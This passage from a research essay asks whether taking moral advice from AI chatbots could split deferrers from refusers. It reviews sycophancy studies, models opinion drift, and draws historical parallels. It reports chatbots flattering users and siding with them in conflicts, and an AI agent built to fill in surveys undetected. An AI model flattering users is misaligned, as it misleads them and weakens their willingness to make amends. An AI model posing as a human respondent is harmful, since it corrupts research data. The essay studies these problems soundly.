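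The researchers also found that the religions involved explained 30% of the variation in the scores, which is the part the models had in common. Another 36% came from differences between models, including how they treated particular religions. On this topic, the models' differing leanings matter at least as much as their shared one. Israelsen and colleagues do not call any of this bias, since a model may have good reason to warn someone about a group that is hard to leave.

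### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several behaviours that researchers have called sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a conflict, supporting their political views and accepting their framing of a problem. Supporting users' existing views comes closest to the table's definition of mirroring, but researchers studying personal advice have mostly looked at conflicts.

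In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. That percentage probably overstates flattery, because the forum had blamed every poster in the sample, so any disagreement with it, even a random error, counted as siding with the user.

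In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote posters' accounts of 2,939 conflicts from the same forum and had four models judge each version. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model judged the same text twice. Retelling the story from another point of view, while keeping the conflict itself the same, changed 24.3%.

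Adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" increased the share of verdicts against the poster by 1.9 percentage points. Models that simply agreed with users would have blamed these posters less, so the models evidently respond to more than the user's stated opinion.

The question's format made a bigger difference. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict from a fixed list, the models blamed the poster alone in 38.2% of cases. When they pasted the story without instructions, as an ordinary user might, the share fell to 9.2%. The second figure is rough, because another AI model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two human raters agreed on the category only about two thirds of the time. The drop is still large enough to suggest that tests with fixed options understate how gently chatbots treat the people who consult them.

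Chatbots may also adjust their answers to what users say other people think. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), Kim and Flanigan told nine models, most of them small or old, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, correct hints fixed 40.2% of the models' wrong answers, and misleading hints spoiled 31.8% of their correct ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

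The equal rates have a simpler explanation. Before any hint, the models gave the answer the researchers counted as correct on only 50.3% of the moral questions, no better than guessing between two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, whether the researchers call a hint helpful should have no bearing on how the model responds to it. The size of the rates is more informative than their equality. More than a third of the moral answers changed after a hint that contained no argument, though GPT-4o changed only about 14% and GPT-4o-mini about 65%. If Anna wrote that her whole family favoured the care home, how much this changed the advice she received could depend heavily on which model she used.

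The best figures from ordinary use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its chatbot Claude what to do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was twice as high when users pushed back. These figures are not comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because Anthropic looked for behaviour such as excessive praise or giving in under pressure, and used one of its own models to score the conversations.

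Flattery can push people apart on one question and in the same direction on another. Suppose Anna and her brother fall out over the care home, and each asks a chatbot who is in the wrong. If it sides with whoever is asking, they move further apart on the care home, but both become less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends than those who talked to one that didn't flatter them. Deferrers could therefore stay divided on most moral questions but become, as a group, slower than refusers to admit fault.

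*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. A conservative and a progressive who bring a model the same problem might then get different arguments, perhaps for the same choice.

### Where chatbots disagree

In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, pairs of models gave the same verdict in 63% to 77% of conflicts. Xu, Zhu and Yan found that nine models also differed in which social groups they favoured in ethical dilemmas. These differences are compatible with the near-identical value profiles that Huang and colleagues found, because models can give the same weight to each value overall and still disagree about particular cases.

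Some of the disagreement is noise. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers. Random differences like this would not divide deferrers into lasting groups. That would require each chatbot to lean the same way for years and its users to keep using it.

Chatbots built for a particular community are more likely to meet those conditions. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, a chatbot based on Shia Islamic sources and scholarship. Its founder, Raza Merchant, built it because general-purpose chatbots often lacked the religious context to answer Shia Muslims accurately. People who defer to hyder.ai would still be guided by their tradition, but would receive its judgments through AI. They might agree more with Shia Muslims who refuse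 AI advice than with people who defer to ChatGPT.

Deferrers might also diverge from one another if they ask for advice in different languages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that models' moral judgments change with the language of the prompt and match human judgments better in some languages than in others. A Western lean in the models might add to this divergence. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations. The study tested the models' estimates of what people value, so it doesn't show that the models' advice leans the same way.

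For now, rival chatbots could divide people only to a limited extent, because one company has most of the market. OpenAI's GPT models had about 77% of the worldwide market for chatbots that people use directly through the developer, according to a 2025 estimate that Israelsen and colleagues cite.

### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should fairly describe the significant views on contested questions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be balanced and, by default, reticent about its own opinions on the most divisive issues. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either document. Anthropic says that, under the constitution, Claude should be honest and respect the user's autonomy when giving personal guidance.

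Rules about balance suit questions about abortion better than they suit Anna's question. Care homes are not a divisive political issue, and she wants to know what to do. A chatbot that followed the rules closely would set out the considerations and leave the decision to her, which should weaken any pull towards one answer. But the idea that the decision is hers is also a moral position, and someone who believes children must look after their parents could reasonably object to it.

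The rules also describe how companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how training makes them behave. Cheung and colleagues found a preference for inaction that seems to have come from training meant to make the models better chatbots.

### Which case the evidence favours

In personal conflicts, the evidence suggests that chatbots tend to mirror the user's opinion, though they do not simply repeat it. Chatbots also share a common lean, which is clearer in their reasons than in their verdicts. They stress autonomy and well-being and seldom mention religion. Where models agree on values, their average is close to the human average. Their leanings conflict most on questions such as which religion to join, and these conflicts could grow if more communities build their own chatbots.

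If the four deferrers in the example asked today's chatbots about a care home, most would probably hear some support for the view they already held. Their average would then stay near 50, while their reasons became more alike. The third condition for a lasting split, a shared pull that refusers do not follow, is therefore only partly met. The most likely sources of such a pull are the chatbots' secular framing of personal problems and their tendency to excuse the user, though neither would necessarily make deferrers and refusers disagree about care homes.

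A model update could change this quickly. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on made-up relationship problems designed to discourage flattery. When giving relationship guidance, it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else changed between the two versions.

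Less flattery is probably better for the person seeking advice, but it could shift deferrers' views more strongly in the same direction. When advice depends less on who is asking, people with different views are more likely to get the same answer. If that answer favoured care homes, deferrers who used to hear their own views repeated would start moving towards that position. Companies have a commercial reason to keep some flattery, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

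An update can also reverse a chatbot's lean. If the most popular chatbot favoured care homes this year and care by the family next year, its users might move apart from refusers and then back again. Researchers could check for this by putting the same dilemmas to each major release, in the free-form style people use, and varying the user's stated views. A lean that lasted only one release would be unlikely to produce a lasting gap, however strong it was.

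## Estimating the gap and detecting it in survey data

Even if the most popular chatbots held one position for decades, how far deferrers and refusers drifted apart would also depend on how much people talk to each other and on the refusers' own moral authorities. A small model shows how these influences trade off. Nobody has measured its inputs, so the numbers below illustrate how a gap behaves and are not a forecast.

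### A model of two groups

People again rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they favour a care home for an ageing parent. The deferrers' average is d and the refusers' average is r. AI advice supports a rating of m, and the refusers' anchor, such as Ben's church, supports a rating of t. Each period, which could be a year, the averages change like this:

- Change in d = a(m − d) + c(r − d)
- Change in r = b(t − r) + c(d − r)

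Here a is the strength of the AI's pull on deferrers, b is the strength of the anchor's pull on refusers, and c is the strength of contact, which draws each group towards the other. If a is 0.05, the AI moves deferrers 5% of the remaining distance to its position each period.

The averages stop moving when the pulls on each group cancel out. For deferrers, this happens when a(m − d) = c(d − r), so they end up (c/a)(d − r) short of the AI's position. For refusers, it happens when b(r − t) = c(d − r), so they end up (c/b)(d − r) away from their anchor. Adding those two distances to the gap itself gives the whole distance between the anchor and the AI:

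m − t = (d − r)(1 + c/a + c/b)

The final gap is therefore:

d − r = (m − t) / (1 + c/a + c/b)

In the table, the AI supports 70, the anchor supports 50, everyone starts at 50, and a is 0.05.

| Contact (c) | Anchor (b) | Deferrers end at | Refusers end at | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 65.6 | 54.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
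| 0 | 0.05 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

With strong contact and equally strong pulls, the gap is only 4 points, even though AI advice has raised the deferrers' average by 12 points and the refusers' by 8. A researcher who measured only the gap would wrongly conclude that AI advice had little effect.

The gap eventually closes when refusers have no anchor, because they gradually pick up the AI's position from the deferrers they know. Refusing AI is therefore not enough to keep a group's values distinct. But if a period is a year, the gap can take longer than a lifetime to close. With contact of 0.02 and no anchor, it peaks at about 9 points around period 27 and is still half that size in period 94.

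Early measurements are also a poor guide to the final gap. The two groups start out in agreement, so the gap grows by 1 point in the first period regardless of how much contact they have. After five periods, it is 3.1 points with contact of 0.10 and 4.2 points with contact of 0.02, but the final gaps are 4 and 11 points.

If refusers are a small minority, they will meet deferrers far more often than most deferrers meet a refuser. With contact of 0.02 for deferrers and 0.10 for refusers, and a and b both at 0.05, the final gap is 20 / (1 + 0.4 + 2) = 5.9 points. The refusers end up nearly 12 points from their anchor, and the deferrers only about 2 points from the AI. A small minority therefore has to limit contact, or have a very strong anchor, to keep its views.

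### When people stop listening

The model assumes that people listen to the other group however far apart their views are. Bounded-confidence models drop this assumption. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues) simulates people who meet in random pairs and adjust their opinions only if those opinions differ by less than a threshold. In *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), each person moves to the average of all the opinions close enough to their own.

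Both rules can produce lasting camps without any outside influence. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, explains that when everyone has the same threshold, any two people who still disagree at the end must differ by more than that threshold. According to *Persuasion dynamics*, a threshold above about 30% of the opinion scale leads to consensus, while a lower one leaves several large clusters.

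Suppose deferrers and refusers ignore each other once their averages are more than 10 points apart. With contact of 0.10, the gap never exceeds its final value of 4 points, so the cut-off makes no difference. With contact of 0.02, the gap passes 10 points in period 25 and contact stops. The gap passes 15 points 14 periods later and keeps growing towards 20. If only the refusers stopped listening, they would still influence the deferrers somewhat, and the gap would end at about 14 points.

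This sudden break depends on treating each group as one person, but real groups overlap. If ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 28% of deferrer–refuser pairs are within 10 points of each other when the group averages are equal. When the averages are 11 points apart, about 26% still are, so hardly anyone has lost a conversation partner. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same 11-point gap reduces the share from 84% to 44%. The cut-off therefore matters mainly when each group is already uniform. Chatbots that make deferrers more alike could help create that uniformity, even if they don't change the deferrers' average.

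People may also keep listening to someone they disagree with if they share other things with that person. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants most often chose the adviser who shared their values but recommended the opposite option.

Axelrod modelled this idea in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997). Each simulated person has a fixed location and a culture made up of several features, such as language, religion and dress. The more features two neighbours share, the more likely one is to copy a further feature from the other. Neighbours become more alike, yet the map can still end up divided into regions with different cultures. *Bridging Computational Social Science and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the borders last because each region, as it becomes uniform, loses the features it shared with the next one, and neighbours with no features in common stop interacting.

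Under Axelrod's rule, Anna and Ben could disagree completely about care homes and still influence each other, because they share a language, a town and perhaps a football team. Contact would break down only if the disagreement over AI advice coincided with most of their other differences. It therefore matters whether refusal becomes tied to party, religion or region.

The borders between cultures in Axelrod's model are also fragile. Flache and Macy (2011) noted in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* that the model's diversity collapses when people occasionally change a feature at random. A chance change can give people on either side of a border something in common, and they then start copying each other again.

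### Models that include AI advisers

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) contains the closest published model to the one above. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values change at random, move towards those of their neighbours, and move towards the values that work best in current circumstances (the "environment"). The assistant also influences them. In the basic version, it has no values of its own, but keeps a running record of the user's past values and pulls the user back towards it.

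This creates a gap that the two-group model misses. If the environment changes at a steady speed v, people without AI trail it by v/w, where w is how strongly people adapt to it. AI users trail it by v(α + λ)/(λw), where α is the assistant's influence and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. With the researchers' default settings (α = λ = 0.1), AI users are twice as far behind.

A chatbot that only repeated its users' values back to them could therefore still make the values of deferrers and refusers diverge if society's norms were changing. Surprisingly, the deferrers would hold the older values. But an anchor such as Ben's church could slow change in refusers' values just as much, and the researchers chose the default settings rather than measuring them.

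Tomašev and colleagues also gave the assistants a fixed set of company values and placed two groups in opposite environments, at +1 and −1. Without the pull of the company values, their result matches the formula above when a equals b. With adaptation and contact both at 0.05, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. Adding a pull of 0.05 from the company values towards the middle moves the groups to +0.25 and −0.25.

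In this case AI brings the groups closer because everyone uses it. In the two-group model only deferrers use it, so it separates them. Who uses AI can therefore matter as much as what it recommends. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that universal access is unrealistic. Their model also has no births or deaths, so it cannot show whether children inherit a gap.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 people, in which some had a language model edit their posts and others didn't use AI. The researchers had measured how such edits shift the opinion in a post, for example in favour of gun control. Each simulated person combined their original opinion with what they read, so the AI acted like an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion.

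Small edits added up. In a simplified version of the model, everyone uses the AI, friends influence each other equally, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards the AI's position. If people give 30% of the weight to their original opinion, the average opinion eventually shifts 1.9 times as far as the edits alone would move it. If they give it only 10%, the average shifts 4.7 times as far as it would from the edits alone. As in the two-group model, people who give less weight to their original opinions move further. In the network simulations on abortion, with 60% of people using the AI, the multiplier reached 8.9.

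Tsirtsis and colleagues report the average opinion of the whole population, not the gap between users and non-users. Their set-up gives little reason to expect a gap. The AI changes what users post, and both groups read much the same posts because the researchers picked the users at random. If AI influenced people mostly through what they read in posts, both groups' opinions would shift together.

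Contact might also affect how strongly AI pulls on deferrers. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions on 50 controversial statements and found that a neutral AI had more effect in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. If that is right, deferrers who mostly meet other deferrers would have a higher a as well as a lower c. With c at 0.02, doubling a to 0.10 raises the final gap from 11.1 to 12.5 points. But the simulated people were language models, and Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on real people.

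The two-group model also keeps the AI's position fixed, although companies may train new models on what users write. If the AI followed the deferrers' average, the refusers' anchor would be the only fixed point left, and both groups would eventually settle there. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a case without such an outside influence, in which people and AI learn from each other, trust the result too much and become confident in false beliefs.

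### Following the same people over time

None of these models shows whether a gap is growing. To find out, researchers need a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. They would ask everyone moral questions before some of them start taking moral advice from AI, ask again at least a year later, and compare how much each group's answers changed.

Suppose that before anyone takes AI advice, future deferrers rate the care home at 55 on average and future refusers rate it at 48. Two years later the averages are 58 and 49. A single survey at that point would find a gap of 9 points, but 7 of those points existed at the start. The deferrers' average rose by 3 points and the refusers' by 1, so the gap grew by 2.

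A gap that grows this slowly takes many people to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − ρ) / 0.1²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). If the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, ρ, is 0.7, their changes vary less than their ratings do, and n is about 940. The table shows n under other conditions.

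| Design | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Panel, correlation of 0.7 between waves | 940 |
| Panel, correlation of 0.5 between waves | 1,570 |
| Panel, correlation of 0.7, a fifth of each group switches sides early on | 2,600 |
| Random offer of AI that turns a fifth of those offered it into deferrers | 23,500 |

If 5% of adults defer, which is only a rough guess, a random sample would need 18,800 people to include 940 deferrers, and more to allow for dropouts. The panel would also have to run until at least the third period, when the gap first exceeds 2 points in the two-group model at either level of contact.

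The questions should cover several moral topics, including some where chatbots favor one side and some where they don't. If deferrers moved away from refusers only on the topics where chatbots favor a side, and moved toward that side, AI advice would be a more likely cause than a general change in deferrers' outlook. Researchers should also ask how many close friends and relatives use AI for moral advice and how involved people are in a church or similar community. Without this information, they could not estimate c or b, or distinguish a gap that is about to level off from one that will keep growing.

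### Ruling out selection effects

Comparing changes in each group's views removes constant differences between the groups, but not differences in trends that were already under way. Younger adults use chatbots more, and their views on family duties might be changing for reasons unrelated to AI. At least two surveys before anyone adopts AI would show whether the views of future deferrers and refusers were already diverging.

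Other characteristics can also create false differences. *The Politics of AI* found that the party gap in workplace AI use came largely from differences in education and occupation, and a moral difference between AI users and non-users could have a similar source.

Comparing people by how much they choose to use AI can be misleading. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, and neither had an overall effect on outcomes such as emotional dependence. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. A researcher surveying heavy and light users would have found the same link and might have blamed the chatbot, but people who were already struggling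 may have used it more. The trial does not settle which explanation is right, because the researchers did not randomize how much people used the chatbot.

Researchers could randomize access to AI by offering a random half of non-users a free subscription and some help getting started, then comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Comparing only those who accepted could bias the estimate, because those people chose to accept. But if the offer turns only a fifth of people into deferrers, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is diluted to 0.02, so this design needs 23,500 people per group. It would be cheaper to recruit people who already ask chatbots moral questions and ask a random half to stop for six months.

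Neither experiment would include committed refusers, who would turn down the subscription and have nothing to give up. Because experiments can measure the effects of AI advice only on people willing to take it, researchers need a panel to track what happens to refusers.

The control group also needs a task. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence policy views, control participants chatted with the AI about travel. This separates the effect of discussing an issue from the effect of using a chatbot at all. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) instead compared chatbots with internet search, which is closer to the choice people face in everyday life. For moral advice, the best comparison might be talking to a friend or relative, as Ben does.

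### Switching sides and AI-written answers

People can change groups between surveys, which can widen the gap even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 deferrers give the care home an average rating of 60 and 100 refusers give it an average of 50. Ten deferrers who rate it at 40 dislike the advice they get and become refusers. The remaining 90 deferrers now average 62.2 and the 110 refusers average 49.1. The gap has grown from 10 points to 13, although nobody's rating has changed.

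Researchers can keep group switching from creating a gap by analyzing people according to the group they started in. But then some "deferrers" no longer take AI advice and some "refusers" do, which makes a real difference look smaller. If a fifth of each group switches soon after the first survey, a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.06, and the panel needs about 2,600 people per group to detect it. Reporting results by both original and current group would show how much of a gap comes from switching.

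AI can also answer the survey. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that fills in questionnaires and evaded detection 99.8% of the time. This shows that AI can answer surveys undetected but doesn't measure how often that happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the survey company Prolific, argue that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the danger.

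Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, about 16% of 400 responses did. So the choice of survey company could greatly affect how many responses contain such text.

In most surveys, AI-written answers only make the data less reliable. Here they could also create a false gap between deferrers and refusers, because deferrers are more likely to let a chatbot answer for them. Suppose both groups' true average is 50 and chatbots' answers average 70. If chatbots write 1% of the deferrers' answers, the deferrers' average rises by 0.2 points. At 16%, it rises by 3.2 points, or 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than the smallest gap the panel was designed to detect.

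It is debatable whether survey answers taken from a chatbot are errors. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a moral question is deferring to it, at least during the survey, but might not follow its answer in a decision about their own mother. Interviewing some participants in person, without a chatbot, would show how much their answers change.

Dishonest respondents are also a problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that some apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who took surveys for the money. Careless answers like theirs would lower the correlation between waves. If it fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the study would need 1,570 respondents per group instead of 940.

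### Existing panels

No published panel appears to have measured people's moral values before and after they began taking moral advice from AI. Several panels have tracked AI use and attitudes to AI. The largest, *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents in two waves over a year. *Evolution of AI perceptions*, from the Knowledge Media Research Center, surveyed the same people six times. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and NORC have also repeated their questions about AI.

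Adding moral questions to one of these panels would be much cheaper than starting a new one. If 5% of the panel used by Angrisani and colleagues deferred to AI, there would be about 610 deferrers. With at least as many refusers and no dropouts, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations between the two groups' average changes in their moral answers.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes an experiment that comes close to testing the effect directly. The six-month study of 600 to 900 adults would compare ordinary chatbot use with use of a chatbot instructed to give balanced perspectives. According to the proposal, nobody has adequately tested how everyday AI use affects political attitudes over such a period. Even if the researchers divided participants into only two equal groups, the smallest difference they could reliably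 detect would be about 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, assuming the same 0.7 correlation. The study would also measure political attitudes, which overlap only partly with moral judgments.

Many people already use chatbots, so a panel that starts now can't measure their moral views from before they began. Older panels could provide this baseline if they asked moral questions before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and can still reach the same people. Researchers would then need to know when each person began asking AI for moral advice. People remember their own chatbot use poorly, but participants who shared their chat histories could supply the dates.

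## Comparing the case with past schisms and refused technologies

Until a panel has followed deferrers and refusers for several years, history is the nearest thing to evidence about a lasting split. People have refused new moral authorities and new technologies before. Some of those refusals produced communities that still live apart, and others came to nothing. For a fair comparison, the same five questions apply to every case:

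1. What was the new authority or technology?
2. Who refused it, and why?
3. Did the two sides' values diverge beyond the original dispute?
4. Which institutions kept them apart?
5. How long did the split take?

For Anna and Ben, the third question matters most, because refusers who differ from deferrers only about AI are not a separate value community.

### Printing and the Reformation

In 1517 the German friar Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, which the Church offered as relief from punishment for sins. He and other reformers later treated the Bible as the highest authority on faith and morals, above popes and councils. Catholics who rejected this view held that the Church must interpret the Bible. Printing let the reformers reach people whose priests opposed them.

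The press's effect is hard to show because cities that had one also tended to be larger, richer and more literate, and might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, addressed this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented his press. Early printers spread out from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner. Rubin used only the differences in press adoption that distance predicts, which leaves out those due to a city's wealth or learning. He found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

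Suppose that 30 of every 100 cities without a press became Protestant (an invented figure). Then at least 59 of 100 similar cities with a press would have become Protestant, and up to 41 would have stayed Catholic. The press greatly helped the new authority but did not guarantee that a city would accept it.

The method works only if distance from Mainz affected a city's religion solely through printing, which is doubtful. Mainz was the seat of a powerful archbishop, whose influence may have kept nearby cities Catholic, which would make Rubin's estimate too low. Trade along the Rhine could have spread Protestant ideas without printing, which would make it too high. The estimate also depends on what counts as having a press. In a 2011 version of the study, Rubin compared cities in the Holy Roman Empire by whether they lay within ten miles of a press, and the difference was 57.4 points.

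Historians had already questioned how far the German pattern extends. Pettegree and Hall, in *The Reformation and the Book*, accept that Luther's supporters dominated the German presses in the early years but doubt that the same was true elsewhere. Dittmar and Seabold (2017), in *New Media and Market Structure*, later looked at competition among printers as well as the presence of a press. A city whose only printer depended on the bishop presumably differed from one with five rival printers. This suggests that the number of independent companies giving AI advice may matter as much as the number of people with access to it.

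The two sides came to differ about more than indulgences. Protestants closed monasteries, let the clergy marry and allowed divorce in some circumstances. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found that the Reformation also promoted the use of everyday languages in printing and education. But rulers made the division last. In 1555, 38 years after Luther's protest, the Peace of Augsburg let most princes in the Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Children on each side then grew up with their own clergy, schools and catechisms.

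### Old Believers and Old Catholics

Nikon, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, began revising its rituals in the 1650s to match Greek practice. Russians had crossed themselves with two fingers and now had to use three. He also changed the spelling of Jesus's name. Many priests and laypeople refused because they saw the old rite as part of the true faith. A church council condemned them in 1666–67, about 14 years after the first changes. In 1682 the state burned their best-known leader, the priest Avvakum, at the stake.

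Because the Old Believers had no bishops, they couldn't ordain priests. Some recruited priests who had left the official church. Others did without priests, and some of these concluded that nobody could validly marry any more. Through the loss of clergy, a dispute over ritual had led to a disagreement about marriage, although nobody had objected to the reforms on that ground. The refusers also split among themselves, so people who refuse AI may not form a single community either.

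Old Believers stayed apart from the official church largely because of the Russian state, which persecuted them, taxed them double for a time, and granted them broad toleration only in 1905. No government treats people who refuse AI anything like this.

The Old Catholics are a closer parallel, because their dispute was about deference. In July 1870, the First Vatican Council declared that the pope cannot err when he formally defines a doctrine on faith or morals for the whole Church. Catholics had to accept such a judgment because of who gave it. Ignaz von Döllinger, a church historian in Munich, and other German-speaking scholars refused to accept the declaration, arguing that the early Church had known no such doctrine. By 1873 the German refusers had their own bishop, consecrated by a bishop from a Dutch church long separated from Rome.

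Within a decade, Old Catholics in Germany and Switzerland had dropped compulsory celibacy for priests. They also gave laypeople a share in governing the church, and in the 1990s the German church began to ordain women. Rejecting infallibility did not require any of these changes. A selection effect explains part of the pattern, since Catholics willing to leave over papal power were probably already more liberal than the rest. But independence also let them act on their views, which they could not have done under Rome.

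The movement stayed small. Dozens of bishops had opposed the decree, but all of them eventually accepted it. Most Catholics with doubts stayed in the Church, where their families, parishes and schools were.

In both cases, most of the wider divergence came after the refusers had separate institutions. Researchers may therefore do better to look for separate schools or congregations before a broad moral gap appears between deferrers and refusers.

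### The Amish and the telephone

The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, are a Protestant community that limits its use of modern technology. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, counts fourteen telephone companies founded in the county between 1898 and 1912. Some Amish families shared telephone lines with neighbouring farms. By 1909 the church had banned telephones from homes, and in 1910 it lost about a fifth of its members. According to Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, today's Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a principal issue in that split. They keep few written records, however, so this account rests partly on the community's memory.

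Shunning could also explain the split. Amish churches expel members who break their baptismal vows, and the remaining members then avoid eating or doing business with them. Strict shunning continues even if the person joins a more liberal Amish or Mennonite church. The group that left in 1910, nicknamed the Peachey Church, gave up strict shunning and accepted telephones and electricity at home, according to the Christian website MAP Ministry. It is unclear from the group's departure alone whether shunning or technology mattered more.

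Related churches provide a rough test of what it took for a church to split over the telephone. The Old Order Mennonites, a related group in the same county, faced the telephone at the same time. In 1907 they agreed that laypeople could have telephones but clergy could not, and they avoided a split, according to the summary of Umble's book *Holding the Line* on the bookseller Woodslane's site. The telephone alone was therefore not enough to divide a church. Old Order Mennonites in Indiana did divide over it that same year, even though one of their elders pleaded that God would mind the discord more than the phone. Mennonites did not shun in the strict Amish way, so strict shunning was not necessary for a split.

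A 1947 lawsuit shows the two parts more clearly. Amish America's *1947* recounts how Andrew Yoder, an Amishman in Ohio, joined a more liberal congregation because he wanted a car to take his disabled daughter to medical treatment. His old church expelled and shunned him, and he sued four of its ministers, claiming that the shunning had caused him economic hardship. The car gave him a reason to leave, and the shunning made leaving expensive and cut the contact through which he might have influenced those who stayed.

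The 1910 departure also changed the people who remained. According to MAP Ministry, the Amish had not fully agreed about new gadgets before then, and losing the members who welcomed the gadgets united the rest on stricter rules. Yet the two sides' wider values did not move far apart. The Peachey group kept plain dress, and both sides remained pacifists who baptised adults.

The Old Order later relaxed the ban in practice. According to LancasterHistory, the church tolerated shared telephones in a barn or a shanty at the end of a farm lane because businesses needed them, but never in the house. Members had to walk to the telephone to make a call, and the neighbours could see them go.

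### Haredi rules on the internet

Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, many of whom consult a rabbi on most parts of life. They had their own schools, courts and marriage customs long before the internet, so refusing technology protects a community boundary that already existed.

In May 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, cites the anthropologist Ayala Fader, who says the rabbis first wanted a total ban but soon settled for filtering. A small industry grew up to sell "kosher" phones, which have a filter or no browser. Ten years later, about 80% of 795 Israeli Haredim in a telephone survey said they used the internet in their daily lives, according to the Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022).

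The ban failed, but rabbis kept some control over what people used the internet for. At a rally in Tiberias in August 2026, one speaker said that even people with permission to use filtered internet for work may not use it for news, shopping or entertainment (Arutz Sheva, 2026).

### Rabbinical rulings on AI

The first rulings on AI came quickly. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim near New York banned it, according to Shtetl, a news site covering Haredi communities. That June, twenty-five prominent Haredi rabbis signed a ban on chatbots, the Jewish journal Sapir reported.

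The campaign intensified in 2026. In January, leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned technical measures to block AI on phones and a day of fasting. In February, senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty called AI "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In May, the leader of the Satmar Hasidim told followers to avoid any device that can reach AI, including kosher phones. He also said that anyone who knows of a person with access to AI must report it to the school or institution, Israel National News reported.

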